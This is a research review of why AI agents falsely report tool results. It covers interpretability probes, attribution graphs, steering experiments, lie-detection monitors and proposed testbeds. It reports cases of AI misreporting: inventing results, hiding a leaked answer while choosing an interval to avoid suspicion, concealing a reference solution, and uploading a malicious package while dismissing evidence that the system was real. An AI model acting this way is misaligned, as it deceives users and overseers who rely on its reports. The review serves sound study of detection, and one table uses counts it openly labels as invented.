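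The phrase could have several causes. People who write down the cosine of a large number have usually used a calculator, so the phrase may simply be a likely continuation. Haiku may also have learned to present numbers with a source. Neither cause requires the model to work backwards from an answer, and in this version of the problem the user had not suggested an answer.

An agent's false report often combines a claim to have acted with a result, as in "I ran the tests and all 14 passed." Different mechanisms could produce the two, in which case a graph of how the model produced the number 14 would explain little about why it claimed to have run the tests.

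### Starting from "passed"

Backward-chained reasoning is a third candidate explanation for false completion claims, after a misfiring recognition signal and a default of reporting success. On this account, the agent starts from "task complete" and invents details to support it, much as the model started from the user's suggested answer of 4 and invented the intermediate value 0.8 to reach it.

An honest agent would read the test output, count the passes and state the verdict. An agent working backwards would start from the verdict "passed" and fill in what a report of passing tests normally contains, including a number of tests. In the sentence "All 14 tests passed", the number comes before the verdict, just as the cosine came before the final answer, so a model working backwards would need to represent the verdict before writing it.

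Haiku can plan ahead in this way when it writes poetry. Lindsey and colleagues gave it the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. Steering these features changed the final word only when done at the line break. The team found planned words in about half of the poems they examined. This shows that a model can choose an ending and write towards it, though a rhyming word isn't a statement about what the model has done.

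Backward chaining could also combine with the other mechanisms. A default of reporting success, or a misfire triggered by "status: ok", might produce the verdict, and backward chaining would then fill in the details. It adds the prediction that those details should change when the desired outcome changes.

Working backwards from the desired outcome explains the test example less well than the arithmetic. If the answer is 4 and the multiplier is 5, the other factor must be 0.8. But "passed" could describe 9, 14 or 200 tests, so the number must come from something other than the desired outcome.

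In a closer parallel, a developer asks an agent to raise test coverage (the share of the code that the tests run) to at least 80%, the coverage tool returns nothing, and the agent reports 82%. If the agent derived that figure from the target, raising the target to 90% should produce a figure above 90%. An agent that guessed a typical figure would report about the same number for either target.

### A hint that the agent does not receive

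The analogy is weak at its starting point. The user gave Haiku the answer, 4, in the prompt, and the graph could trace its influence from there, but a developer who asks an agent to run some tests has not told it that they passed.

The agent's context may still contain the desired outcome. The request might require all tests to pass, or the agent might have written "confirm tests pass" in its plan. But such text states a goal, whereas the user in the cosine problem reported a result. A model would have to treat the goal as already met.

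Because attribution graphs hold attention patterns fixed, the Haiku graph also doesn't show why the model attended to the hint. Lindsey and colleagues conjecture that features related to sycophancy (a tendency to agree with the user) or to using hints may be involved. Similarly, a graph of an agent's report would not show why the agent started from the desired outcome when the empty tool result was also in the context.

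### Answers settled before the written reasoning

Two studies from 2026 show that models other than Haiku can lean towards an answer before they write any reasoning. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave three open models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. They studied only replies whose reasoning did not mention the hint, and counted a reply as motivated if the model switched to the hinted option.

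Probes trained on the activity just before the reasoning began predicted motivated replies with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.82. Some of this signal might reflect the model's uncertainty about the question, since a hint is presumably more likely to change an uncertain answer. Mirtaheri and Belkin did not test whether the activity their probes detected caused the model to follow the hint.

They also trained probes to identify the hinted option. In one layer of Qwen3-8B, on one set of questions, probe accuracy was 99% at the start of the reasoning, fell close to chance (25%) in the middle and returned to 95% near the end. The model seems to return to the hint as it approaches its answer. But probes could often recover the hint even when the model had not followed it, so recovering the hint does not show that the model used it.

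The most effective hint was an answer that the researchers inserted as the model's own earlier reply before asking it to explain its reasoning. An agent is in a similar position when it has written that a step succeeded and must then summarise its work.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, added a causal test. They gave five open models (1.5 to 9 billion parameters) yes-or-no questions about anachronisms, social behaviour, sports and logic. A probe applied just before the reasoning predicted the final answer with an AUROC above 0.9 on most tasks, but only 0.69 to 0.88 on logic. Written reasoning improved accuracy most on the logic questions, so the models probably worked out more of those answers as they wrote.

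Steering along the probe's direction often reversed the answer, and the written reasoning sometimes changed to support the new one. In one example, a steered model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and used this to justify its wrong answer. In other cases, the model stated true premises and then drew a conclusion that did not follow.

The invented premise resembles an agent's invented result more closely than a wrong answer alone would, because the model produced false evidence for its conclusion. However, Cox and colleagues steered the model throughout its reply, including the final answer, so some reversals may have happened because steering changed the answer directly, without any earlier commitment by the model. They also had little success steering the one reasoning model they tried.

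### Tool decisions decoded before the reasoning

*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, April 2026) applied the same approach to tool use. It tested two open reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two benchmarks in which a tool call is sometimes the wrong response, for instance because the available tools don't suit the request or the user left out necessary information.

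Before a model had written any of its reasoning, linear probes could predict whether the model would eventually call a tool. Their AUROC was above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three. The probes did worse shortly after the reasoning began, then recovered. In more than 80% of cases, the decision they detected before the reasoning matched the one they detected at its end.

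A probe may be able to predict what a model will do before the model has decided. For example, when a user asks for a song and the only tool sets the volume, the mismatch is already in the prompt. A probe could detect the mismatch, and the model could still use its reasoning to decide what to do about it.

Esakkiraja and colleagues therefore steered the models along a direction similar to the tool-call vector that Gong and colleagues found, but these models reasoned in text before acting. The table shows how often the strongest steering reversed the decision. Each figure is based on 100 examples.

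| Model | Benchmark | Call prevented | Call induced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 58% | 79% |

Steering along an unrelated direction, taken from a true-or-false task, reversed no decisions, so the effect depended on the direction, although the models often resisted the steering. The researchers steered both before and during the reasoning, so the results do not show that a decision made at the start determined everything that followed.

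The text the models wrote after a reversal is more relevant to false reports. In one example, a user said "play baby Shark" and the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B explained that it couldn't play the song. With steering, it noted the same limitation but reasoned that it should call the tool anyway, and set the volume to 100.

Two language models classified how the reasoning had changed. They gave the same label to 161 cases in which steering induced a call. In 108 of these, the steered model invented support for the call, such as a fact, a parameter value or a user intention. In another 48, it acknowledged an obstacle but dismissed it with a weak justification.

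Preventing a call had a different effect. The model invented support in only 4 of the 88 cases on which the judges agreed. More often it hedged at length or wavered between options. One likely reason is that a tool call has values to fill in. A model that is pushed into setting a volume must choose a number, even if the user never gave one. The report "All 14 tests passed" also needs a number, so a push towards reporting success could lead a model to invent one. The experiment did not test this, because it ended with the decision to call a tool and did not ask the models to report results.

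### Evidence interpreted to fit the task

A review that Anthropic published in September 2026 provides behavioural evidence from more capable agents. It covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

Anthropic attributes part of this behaviour to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify its actions. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. In its reasoning, the model repeatedly described the internet it had reached as a simulation.

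The investigators showed each tool output from that incident to a separate copy of Mythos 5, without the surrounding transcript. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be likely signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly treated the evidence as real at only about 1% of its steps. The gap was smaller for an internal research model, whose copies judged 66% of the evidence from one period to be signs of a real system, compared with 31% in the original transcript.

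These gaps show that context changed how the models interpreted the same outputs, but bias may not explain all of the change. Unlike the copies, the original models had read the instruction that there was no internet access, which gave them some reason to suspect a simulation.

Another experiment is better evidence that the model's conclusion came before its stated reasoning. The investigators returned to the point just before Mythos 5 committed to uploading the package and added signs that the system was real. The model then said the target might be real in 88% of replies, up from about 11%, but it continued its attack about as often as before, in roughly 45% of cases. An unambiguous statement that the host was on the public internet did stop the model from uploading the package by its original route, so the conclusion was not completely fixed.

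The model's answers also depended on their apparent audience. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to ordinary follow-up questions, and in 27% when the investigators described the question as a private note that operators would not see.

These cases show how the models justified continuing a task, not how they reported finished work. The models also misread real evidence more than they invented new evidence, so the cases resemble "All 14 tests passed" less closely than Haiku's 0.8 does. Anthropic also applied interpretability tools to the transcripts but considers the results inconclusive on their own, so the review does not establish an internal mechanism.

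During the training of Mythos 5, Anthropic used a classifier to look for milder forms of biased reasoning, and it flagged about 2% to 3% of training episodes. In about a tenth of the flagged episodes, the model explained away a failure. In one example, it could not work out why a test was failing and dismissed the failure as an unrelated glitch. An agent that reasoned this way could report success even after reading an accurate test result.

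## What has been seen inside models that misreport tool results

A model could give a false report without representing that it is false if a recognition signal misfires, if it reports success by default, or if it reasons backward from a conclusion. A fourth possible cause is a knowing misreport, in which the model represents the true result but reports something else.

The most direct internal evidence comes from Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), which analyzes the model's activity in one case where it invented a result.

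### A tool that returned 492

When a tool returned a wrong or surprising result, Opus 4.6 sometimes told the user that the tool had returned the expected one. Anthropic found this behaviour through automated audits, in which an AI investigator puts the model into simulated situations and looks for misconduct.

In one such situation, the user's message contained a maths problem and described a program. The correct answer was 491, but the tool returned 492. Opus 4.6 told the user that the tool had returned 491.

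This is an invented result even though 491 is the right answer. A user who wanted only the answer would lose nothing, but a developer would not learn that the tool was faulty. Unlike in the case of the empty test result, the tool returned a usable value and the model replaced it.

### Two answers in competition

The researchers first found active features related to bugs and deception, so they suspected that the model meant to deceive the user. They then computed an attribution graph using crosscoders, which are similar to transcoders but can have features that span several layers. The graph suggested a more ordinary explanation.

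The graph contained two paths to the number in the report. One began at the tool result, where a feature for "ends in 92" was active, and promoted 492. The other began in the user's message. The model had worked out the answer while reading the problem, before it called the tool, and a feature for "ends in 91" was active there. As the model wrote its report, it attended to both places, and the earlier answer won. Leaving out smaller influences, the competition comes down to one difference:

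score for 491 − score for 492 = push from the earlier answer − push from the tool result

Anthropic concludes that the false number came from attention to the model's own earlier computation and not from an intention to deceive.

The tool's result therefore reached the computation behind the report, but something else influenced the report more. This explanation doesn't require a misfiring recognition signal or a default of reporting success. It is closer to the copying account of unusable tool results, except that here the model copied from the wrong place. The failure also resembles the hallucinations that Chen and colleagues repaired by amplifying evidence that had too little influence.

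It is unclear why the model reported its earlier answer instead of the tool's. Perhaps tools in training nearly always returned the correct answer, so a model that relied on its own calculation would have scored as well as one that read the tool's output. The difference would appear only when a tool made a mistake. This is conjecture, and the case study does not examine training.

Anthropic also does not report intervening on the model in this episode. A test equivalent to the steering tests on Haiku would suppress the "ends in 91" feature and check whether the model then reports 492. Without that test, the graph is a well-specified hypothesis about one output in one conversation.

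The explanation also applies only where the model has its own answer to compete with the tool's. It could cover sums and the output of short programs, but not a fictional customer's bank balance, which the model has no way to work out. The report "All 14 tests passed" falls in between. An agent that had read the test file and just repaired the code might already have counted 14 tests and expect them to pass. If it attended to those expectations when it wrote its report, it could attribute them to the tool, as Opus 4.6 did with 491.

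### Activation oracles

The researchers also used an activation oracle, a language model that describes another model's internal activity in words. They fine-tuned an early version of Opus 4.6 to take residual stream activity from a chosen token and write 256 tokens about what that activity represents. They later applied the oracle to newer versions of the model too.

An oracle can describe a wider range of properties than a probe, which is limited to one, or a sparse autoencoder, which is limited to a fixed dictionary of features. Its output might describe the language of the text, the grammatical role of a word, the model's interpretation of the situation, or how the text is likely to continue.

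Anthropic illustrates this with the rhyme that Lindsey and colleagues used to study planning. The input was the activity at the line break after "He saw a carrot and had to grab it." The oracle described a humorous children's verse whose next line would probably mention a rabbit, which agrees with the "rabbit" features that the earlier study found at the same point in Haiku. But the oracle got details wrong. It misquoted the line, once as "He saw a carrot and quickly grabbed it", and guessed that the text came from the internet of about 2015 to 2020.

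In April, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview renamed the method "activation verbalizer" and warned that the descriptions it produces may include invented details. The company treats a concept as well supported only if it recurs, especially across several tokens, so a single striking sentence from an oracle is weak evidence.

### Signs of deception after the false number

The graph was evidence against deception, but other measurements seemed to be evidence for it. The table separates what the researchers observed in the 492 episode from what they inferred.

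| Method | Observation | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution graph | The path from the earlier answer outweighed the path from the tool result | The model did not insert 491 in order to deceive |
| Sparse autoencoder features | Features for deception and incorrect information were active after the model wrote 491 | The model then recognised the discrepancy |
| Activation oracle | It described the token after 491 as part of a deceptive response | The model associated the number with deception |
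| Sampling the user's next message | Simulated users wrote replies such as "hmm, are you sure?" | The model recognised that its report was false |

For the last of these, the researchers had Opus 4.6 continue the conversation as the user. In one continuation, the simulated user asked whether the output was really 491.

Anthropic takes these results together to mean that the model first reported 491 because of its earlier calculation, then registered the mismatch and interpreted its own behaviour as misleading or even deceptive.

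The order matters because a transformer processes text from left to right, so activity at the tokens after "491" can't have influenced the choice of "491". That activity could have led the model to correct itself in the next sentence, but apparently it didn't. If the activity encoded any information about the falsehood, the model's error at that stage was failing to retract the claim.

Each sign of recognition has another possible explanation. The oracle's output described the assistant as attempting "to provide a subtly wrong answer", but 491 was the right answer, and only the claim about the tool was false. The oracle may have detected a general association with deception and filled in the wrong details, as it did with the carrot. The simulated users may have been responding to the transcript, which contains both 492 and 491. Any attentive reader might ask about the difference. People also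 ask "are you sure?" after accurate answers, and the case study does not report how often that happens.

### An image that was not there

A later case is closer to an empty tool result. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) describes an audit conversation in which someone asked Mythos 5 about an image. The model had received only a placeholder, but it described the image in detail and gave no sign of confusion.

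The researchers examined the model's activity with a natural language autoencoder, a newer tool that also contains a verbalizer. At the tokens of the invented description, the verbalizer repeatedly produced text describing the model as fabricating, which is better evidence than a single such sentence would be.

An internal signal that there is no image suggests that this information was present in the computation but did not stop the answer. That would count against an explanation in which the model failed to detect that the image was missing. But the model was also processing its own description as it wrote, so a signal that arose partway through might have been a reaction to the earlier sentences. Evidence that the model represented the image as missing from the start would have to come from before the first invented detail.

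Anthropic does not treat these descriptions as reliable readings of the model's thoughts. On their own, they indicate that the model associates its situation with a concept such as fabrication, but they do not establish that it reasons with the concept or acts on it. An investigator based on Claude found the examples by searching for places where internal activity did not match what the model had written, so they show that such mismatches occur but not how often.

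### Results with a hidden source

In two other cases, the model reported a result but concealed where it came from. Both concern what a model represents while it writes a misleading account of its work, although the model did not misstate what a tool had returned in either case.

An early version of Mythos Preview was instructed not to read certain database records because they contained the answer to its task. While fixing an unrelated problem, the model wrote too broad a search, and the answer appeared in the output. It submitted the leaked value without disclosing the leak. It also widened the confidence interval, reasoning that it should look "tight but not implausibly tight".

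Anthropic found no worrying features active when the model wrote the search, which suggests the leak was an accident. Features associated with cheating became active once the answer appeared. Features for avoiding suspicion and for strategic manipulation were also active when the model chose the interval.

Unlike in the 492 episode, these signals accompanied the decision to mislead. But the model's written reasoning had already revealed the plan, so the features mainly confirm what a reader would have concluded from it. Anthropic has not seen this kind of cover-up in the final version of the model.

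The June card describes a coding agent based on Mythos 5 that found a reference solution in a project's version history. Nothing prohibited the agent from using it. The agent matched its code to the reference, justified the choice as ordinary engineering, and left the reference out of its final report. At the point where the agent gave this justification, the verbalizer's output described reasoning that had to look like good engineering practice and not just like matching the grader. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that the model represented its justification as a rationalisation.

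A feature's name does not show whether it promotes or restrains a behaviour. In a different Mythos Preview episode, a feature for unsafe and risky code was active while the model searched a computer's memory for login credentials. Suppressing the feature reduced the searching, as expected if it promoted the behaviour. Strongly amplifying it also reduced the searching, because the model stopped and refused. Anthropic suggests that such features represent both the forbidden action and its wrongness. Activity labelled "deception" during a false report could therefore be helping to produce the falsehood, or it could be part of a restraint that was too weak.

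### One model's transcripts read by another

Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, measured a signal of false reporting across many runs. Their benchmark adds pressure to tasks in AppWorld, the set of simulated apps that Advani also used, but an honest reply is always possible. For example, a notice may forbid part of the task, or a service may limit the number of searches.

In one task, an agent had to forward an email containing a return label, but the attachment was unreadable. One agent told the user about the problem. Another wrote its own text file, gave it the label's filename, emailed it, and reported that it had sent the printable label. The second run scored higher for task completion, and rewarding such runs could teach a model to report success falsely.

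A language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, compared each report with the record of what the agent had done and seen. It used three labels: falsification for an explicit claim that the record contradicts, concealment for leaving out a known problem, and equivocation for playing one down. The labels describe the agent's behaviour, whatever its intent. The share of runs with a misleading report ranged from zero for Claude Opus 5 to 24.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Opus 5 often falsely claimed to have read everything in Tosato's file reviews, so its result here probably reflects the tasks as much as the model.

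Zhang and colleagues could not measure activity inside Gemini because it is a closed model. Instead, they passed transcripts through GLM-4.7-Flash, an open model, and trained probes on its activity at layer 27. Each probe scored every token the agent had written, and the highest score was the run's score.

The falsification probe achieved an AUROC of 0.979 on real Gemini runs, 37 with a falsification and 295 without. The share of falsifications it caught depended heavily on how many false alarms the researchers allowed.

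| False alarms allowed, per neutral turn | Falsifications detected | Any misleading report detected |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% | 17.9% |
| 2% | 56.8% | 35.9% |
| 5% | 100% | 74.4% |

The last column combines the probes for all three labels. It is based on 39 runs, only two more than the falsification column, so it provides almost no evidence about concealment or equivocation.

The false-alarm rates apply to single turns and the detection rates to whole runs, which makes the probe look more selective than it would be in use. Runs in the benchmark averaged 16 turns. If false alarms were independent, the chance of at least one in an honest run of that length at the 2% setting would be

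1 − 0.98¹⁶ ≈ 28%

The true figure may be lower, because alarms probably cluster in particular runs. Even so, a monitor with these settings would miss more than 40% of the falsifications and flag a fair number of honest runs.

### Why the probe does not reveal Gemini's mechanism

The probe never had access to anything inside Gemini. It read what GLM computed from the text that Gemini had left behind:

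GLM's activity = f(transcript)

Two Gemini runs with identical transcripts would therefore get identical scores, even if Gemini's internal computations differed. In one run from the benchmark, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its search quota, deleted no emails, and reported that it had deleted all the eligible ones. Gemini might have registered the failure and lied about it, missed the failure, or reported success by default. In all three cases, GLM's input would contain the same contradiction between the record and the report.

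A high AUROC shows that GLM's activity contains information related to the label, which may include surface features that merely accompany false reports. This is evidence about how GLM processes a false report when reading it, and it doesn't show how Gemini came to write one.

If researchers replay a run through the model that wrote it, with everything that was in its context, they recover the model's original activity apart from small numerical differences. The difficulty arises when they replay the run through a different model.

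The result complicates the interpretation of the 492 episode. GLM's activity distinguished false reports from accurate ones even though GLM had told no lies in these runs. Opus 4.6 had also just processed a transcript that contained a contradiction when its deception features became active. Those features may have become active because the model was reading the contradiction, and the same thing might have happened if somebody else had written "491".

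### The same denial as a lie and as the truth

Testing whether a model's internal activity reveals more than the transcript does requires cases in which the text is the same and only the model differs. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) compares two models that gave the same denial of having a particular hidden goal. The first had been trained to pursue that goal and was lying, while the second did not have the goal and was telling the truth.

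The researchers removed the written reasoning so that the transcripts had the same structure, then applied a probe to each model's own activity. The probe, a small transformer that combined information across tokens and layers, separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995, which a reader could not have done from the text. The two models have different weights, so part of the difference might come from other effects of their training, but the researchers had trained the probe on a separate collection of lies.

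That collection contains 163,016 transcripts, almost none of them written by the models the researchers probed. When a probe trained on falsehoods written by others detects a model's own, it suggests that reading a lie and telling one activate some of the same directions. This overlap makes the method more useful for monitoring, but it also makes it harder to tell whether a given signal reflects an intention to lie or recognition of a lie.

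One part of the collection consists of assistants misrepresenting their earlier tool calls, which is close to inventing actions, but the definition behind its labels limits what it can show. Hollinsworth and colleagues aim to detect statements that a model believes are false, and they count a model as believing something if its context contains clear evidence for it, such as a tool result. By that rule, the claim that the tool returned 491 would be a knowing falsehood, because 492 is in the context. But an account of invented results has to establish whether the model had registered and used that evidence when it made the claim.

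The researchers often measure a model's activity while it answers a follow-up question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" The experiments by G. and Lindsey suggest that a model may judge who wrote a passage only when it needs the answer. If honesty works similarly, the model might recognize that its report was false only when asked, and not while writing it.

### How much the models knew

Saying that a model knowingly misreports a tool result involves several claims that need different evidence. The weakest is that the true result is active in the computation that produces the report, but the model reports another value. The 492 episode supports this claim because the path from the tool result was active and promoted the right number, but it is a single episode without an intervention.

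A stronger version adds that the model represents the claim as false before making it. The concealed database answer is the best evidence for this, because the model discussed how to avoid suspicion before it submitted the misleading interval. o3-mini's denial that it had skipped steps is similar evidence, because its written reasoning contradicted the denial. The invented image description may be another example, if the signal of fabrication appeared before the description. The 492 episode is not an example, because the recognition the researchers reported came after the model produced the number.

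None of these internal studies shows the strongest version, in which a model makes a false claim about a tool result in order to mislead. Researchers traced only one such misreport, and its graph points to a different cause. The agents that faked tool calls during the attack on Hugging Face probably intended to mislead, but the evidence for that comes from their transcripts, not from the models' internals.

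When a tool returns an empty result instead of the number of passing tests, the model can't represent the true number. A knowing misreport would then mean representing that the number is missing and supplying one anyway. Gemini 2.5 Flash could usually recognise an unusable payload when its instructions required it to check, but it may not have done so in the replies in which it invented a value.

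## Testbeds in which the truth about the agent's actions is known

Gemini 2.5 Flash's replies can't show whether it detected that a value was missing before it invented one, and its weights are not public. To find out how such errors arise, researchers would need a model whose internals they can inspect, in a testbed that records everything the agent did and received.

### What a benchmark can leave out

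A behavioural benchmark can test any model that accepts prompts, but researchers need open weights to trace how a false report arose. They also have to examine the model that wrote the report, not another model reading its transcript.

They also need a log of every call and result, exactly as the model received them. A benchmark can sometimes score a report by checking the final state of a database, but explaining an invented result requires knowing what was in the context when the model wrote it.

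Prompts that differ in a single fact, like the one-verb pairs used to study tool calls, let researchers attribute a change in the report to that fact. Singh, Kroiz and colleagues, in *Why Did My Model Do That?*, call such changes by far their most effective way of testing why an agent acted as it did. In one of their settings, an agent had to improve a fundraising email for a company whose main client used its product for mass surveillance. Kimi K2.5, an open model, raised concerns in the email 65% of the time, but only 35% of the time when the researchers removed the ethically troubling content. Changing the country from Myanmar to Sweden had an effect only once they had also removed several other motives. Because one factor can hide the effect of another, a testbed should vary its factors in combination.

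The truth of the agent's report should depend on one or a few tokens, because an attribution graph explains a single token and activation patching needs a score to compare. "All 14 tests passed" works because replacing "passed" with "failed" reverses the claim. A summary that misleads by omission is much harder to trace.

Finally, the model should produce the calls and reports itself. Singh and colleagues traced one case of deception by DeepSeek R1 to the model staying consistent with earlier behaviour that the researchers had constructed for it. Researchers can write the tool results freely, though, because these never come from the model in real use.

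### Eight versions of one test run

A design that meets these requirements could pair each of four results with each of two histories. Suppose a project's build service runs the tests when the agent asks or when someone changes the code, and posts the outcome into the conversation in the same format either way. The agent has one command that starts the tests and another that saves a list of the test files, and both return only the word "accepted".

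In one history, the agent starts the tests and the service posts the outcome. In the other, the agent only saves the list, and the service posts the outcome of a run that a code change started. The developer then asks for a report on the tests. The post shows that all tests passed, shows that some failed, has an empty body, or shows an explicit error. The first three versions include "status: ok".

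Everything else stays the same, including the request and the length of the post. Neutral lines such as version numbers can even out the length. The number of tests varies between projects and appears only in the post, so if the result is empty, any number in the report must be invented. To avoid planting calls, the researchers let the model choose the command and keep projects in which it sometimes chooses each command.

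The counts below are invented to show how to read such an experiment. They cover 200 projects, each in all eight versions, for a total of 1,600 reports.

| Posted result | Call made: "tests passed" | Call made: "I ran the tests" | Call absent: "tests passed" | Call absent: "I ran the tests" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All passed | 196 | 188 | 194 | 31 |
| Some failed | 3 | 185 | 4 | 12 |
| Empty, status ok | 46 | 171 | 24 | 20 |
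| Explicit error | 5 | 160 | 4 | 9 |

Comparing passed and failed results within one history isolates how the agent reads evidence. When the agent made the call, claims that the tests passed fall from 196 if the post shows a pass to 3 if it shows a failure, so the content of the post strongly affects the report.

Comparing agents that started the tests with agents that did not, when the test result is the same, isolates memory for actions. When the tests passed, 188 agents that had started them said they had run them, and so did 31 that had not. Those 31 reports contain invented calls, even though the tests really passed. The comparison shows whether an agent's history affects its claim, but not whether the agent used an internal trace or reread its command.

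A reporting default is easiest to see when the agent made no call and the result is empty, because neither the history nor the result contains a verdict. In the example, 24 agents still said that the tests had passed. The researchers would also count invented failures, since some should appear if agents merely disliked leaving the verdict blank.

But "status: ok" could also have misled those 24 agents, which would fit the misfire conjecture. The version with an explicit error can't rule this out, because it both removes the success status and adds evidence of failure. Testing a version with an empty body and no status line would help. If the false reports persisted, that would favour a default over a misfire, and if they disappeared, the reverse.

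The design can also detect a combined effect. When the result was empty, 46 agents that had made the call reported success, compared with 24 that had not made it. The difference is 11 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 18 if the groups are treated as independent. If the difference is real, it would suggest that starting the tests makes an agent more likely to claim that they passed.

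Counting reports is only the start. For each project, researchers would also measure how strongly the model leans towards the false word:

m = logit("passed") − highest logit among the honest alternatives

They would measure this score at the point where the false and honest wordings diverge, for instance after "The tests". It is useful to compare projects with high scores to projects with low scores. Comparing two reports sampled from the same prompt can't show why one was false, because the model's activity is identical until the first token at which they differ, and sampling picks that token at random.

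A form with a box marked "unknown" would be easier to score than a free-text report, but it might prevent the error, as the required status line mostly did in the 1,024-item benchmark by Sethi and colleagues. Free-text reports need more runs, though. At that benchmark's 8.1% false-report rate for empty results, collecting 100 false reports would take more than 1,200 runs.

### Finding false claims that nobody trained

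Researchers can save time by starting with a model known to make such claims. In *WeirdChat*, Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026) published more than 175,000 annotated transcripts of odd behaviour from six open models. One category covers models that misrepresent their own actions. They searched automatically for prompts that trigger each behaviour, then sampled many responses to estimate its rate, which ranged from 1% to nearly every response. Because the search looked for failures, these rates don't show how common the behaviours are in ordinary use.

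For one of the six, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the search found prompts that make it claim to have run code that it did not run. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, tested whether this reflects an existing tendency. They trained the model on examples of the behaviour but updated only a small random share of an adapter's weights. When they updated 5% of the weights, the score for invented code execution was 0.64 times the score after training the whole adapter. The ratio was 0.00 for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviours for which the search had found no triggering prompts.

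The result is consistent with a tendency that was already present, but it could also reflect resistance to the other two behaviours, which safety training presumably discourages more strongly. Either way, the model is a good candidate for the crossed design because nobody deliberately trained it to invent code execution. The WeirdChat transcripts are less suitable because each behaviour arises from a single user prompt. They resemble o3's claims about its laptop more than a misread tool result.

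### Making models say what they believe is false

A log that contradicts an agent's report shows that the report is false, but not that the model believed it was false. In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) built a testbed at Anthropic for cases in which a model states something it believes to be false. They count any such statement as a lie, whether or not the model intends to deceive. The testbed has five settings, each with separate evidence of what the model knows.

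| Setting | Model | False statement | Evidence that the model knows better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm Pressure | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | A wrong multiple-choice answer when the user implies a harmful purpose | It answers the neutral version correctly |
| MASK | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | A false claim that suits an assigned role | It states the fact correctly without the pressure |
| Password Lock | Sonnet 3.7, trained to do worse at maths without a password | A wrong solution | It is right at least 75% of the time with the password |
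| Secret Side Constraint | Sonnet 3.7, trained to follow encrypted instructions | A denial that it knows of any such instruction | It follows new instructions in the same cipher |
| Auditing game | Claude Haiku 3.5, trained to exploit the biases of reward models | A denial that it has a hidden goal | Some unusual prompts make it reveal the goal |

The team wanted techniques that would work even where nobody can check the truth, so they did not train on labelled lies from these settings. The most effective training used unrelated examples in which a model is told to deceive but answers honestly. In one example, an assistant told to play down dangerous car faults admits this when the user asks. This training raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 52%, and adding a prompt asking for complete honesty raised it to 65%.

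To detect lies, the team asked each model whether a quoted transcript of its own contained false statements. This gave an average AUROC of 0.82, which rose to 0.88 after honesty training and prompting. Steering the model before asking it to judge gave only 0.54, and the team abandoned linear probes after poor early results. A more specific internal signal, a sparse-autoencoder feature for correct multiple-choice answers in Claude Haiku 3.5, detected lies perfectly in the Harm Pressure setting. For agents, a feature that represents a missing result might likewise be more useful than a general direction for dishonesty.

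Anthropic took the doubts of simulated users as a sign that Claude Opus 4.6 had recognised its false report of 491. In one check, Wang and colleagues tried something similar with the password-locked model. Its simulated user called 77% of the wrong solutions wrong, but also 40% of the correct ones, so such doubts are weak evidence about any single reply.

None of the five settings involves a false report about a tool result. The evidence of what the model believes also usually comes from a different prompt, and its beliefs may change between prompts. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) told Gemini that it was Qwen and then had great difficulty getting it to drop the claim. They suspect the prompt had changed what the model believed. Similarly, an agent that can identify an empty result in a neutral test may fail to register it while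 writing a report.

### Models trained to fabricate

Researchers can also train a model to make false statements, which gives them plenty of examples. But training a model to write "all tests passed" whenever the result is empty could create a circuit that natural errors don't use. In a simplified form, a model with a natural default of reporting success might compute

score for "passed" = default − w·a(empty result)

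while the trained model might compute

score for "passed" = v·a(empty result)

A model with the natural default and a trained model could make the same false report. Strengthening the signal for an empty result would make the first model more honest and the trained one less honest. Nobody has measured either circuit, and training might instead strengthen an existing default.

Smith and colleagues compare simple deception to an opossum playing dead, which misleads predators without planning what they will believe. They expect models to implement such reflexes with separate, specialised mechanisms. They also suggest that agents may provide clearer evidence than chat models, because an agent's actions can contradict what it says. This evidence is useful only if researchers check whether the training produced more than a reflex.

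Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) attempted such a check in *Did you lie?*. They reviewed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they supposedly lied about. They then trained 13 models of their own, based on two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models. One type invents academic citations when asked about AI safety and denies it when questioned. The team kept only training examples whose written reasoning showed the hidden belief.

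Some of the models were also tested on unfamiliar tasks. For instance, a model trained to secretly believe that the user is female should choose feminine forms when translating the user's words into French. Averaged over the male and female versions, models built on one Qwen base used the intended gender in 60% of cases, and those built on the other did so in 78%. The belief therefore affected behaviour outside training, though not consistently.

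Most lie detectors did much worse on these models than on models that a prompt had told to lie. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on lies and on honest statements, and chance is 0.5. Median balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.52 for a probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions, from 0.85 to 0.50 for a method based on answers to unrelated questions, and from 0.81 to 0.65 for a probe applied as the model answered "did you lie?"

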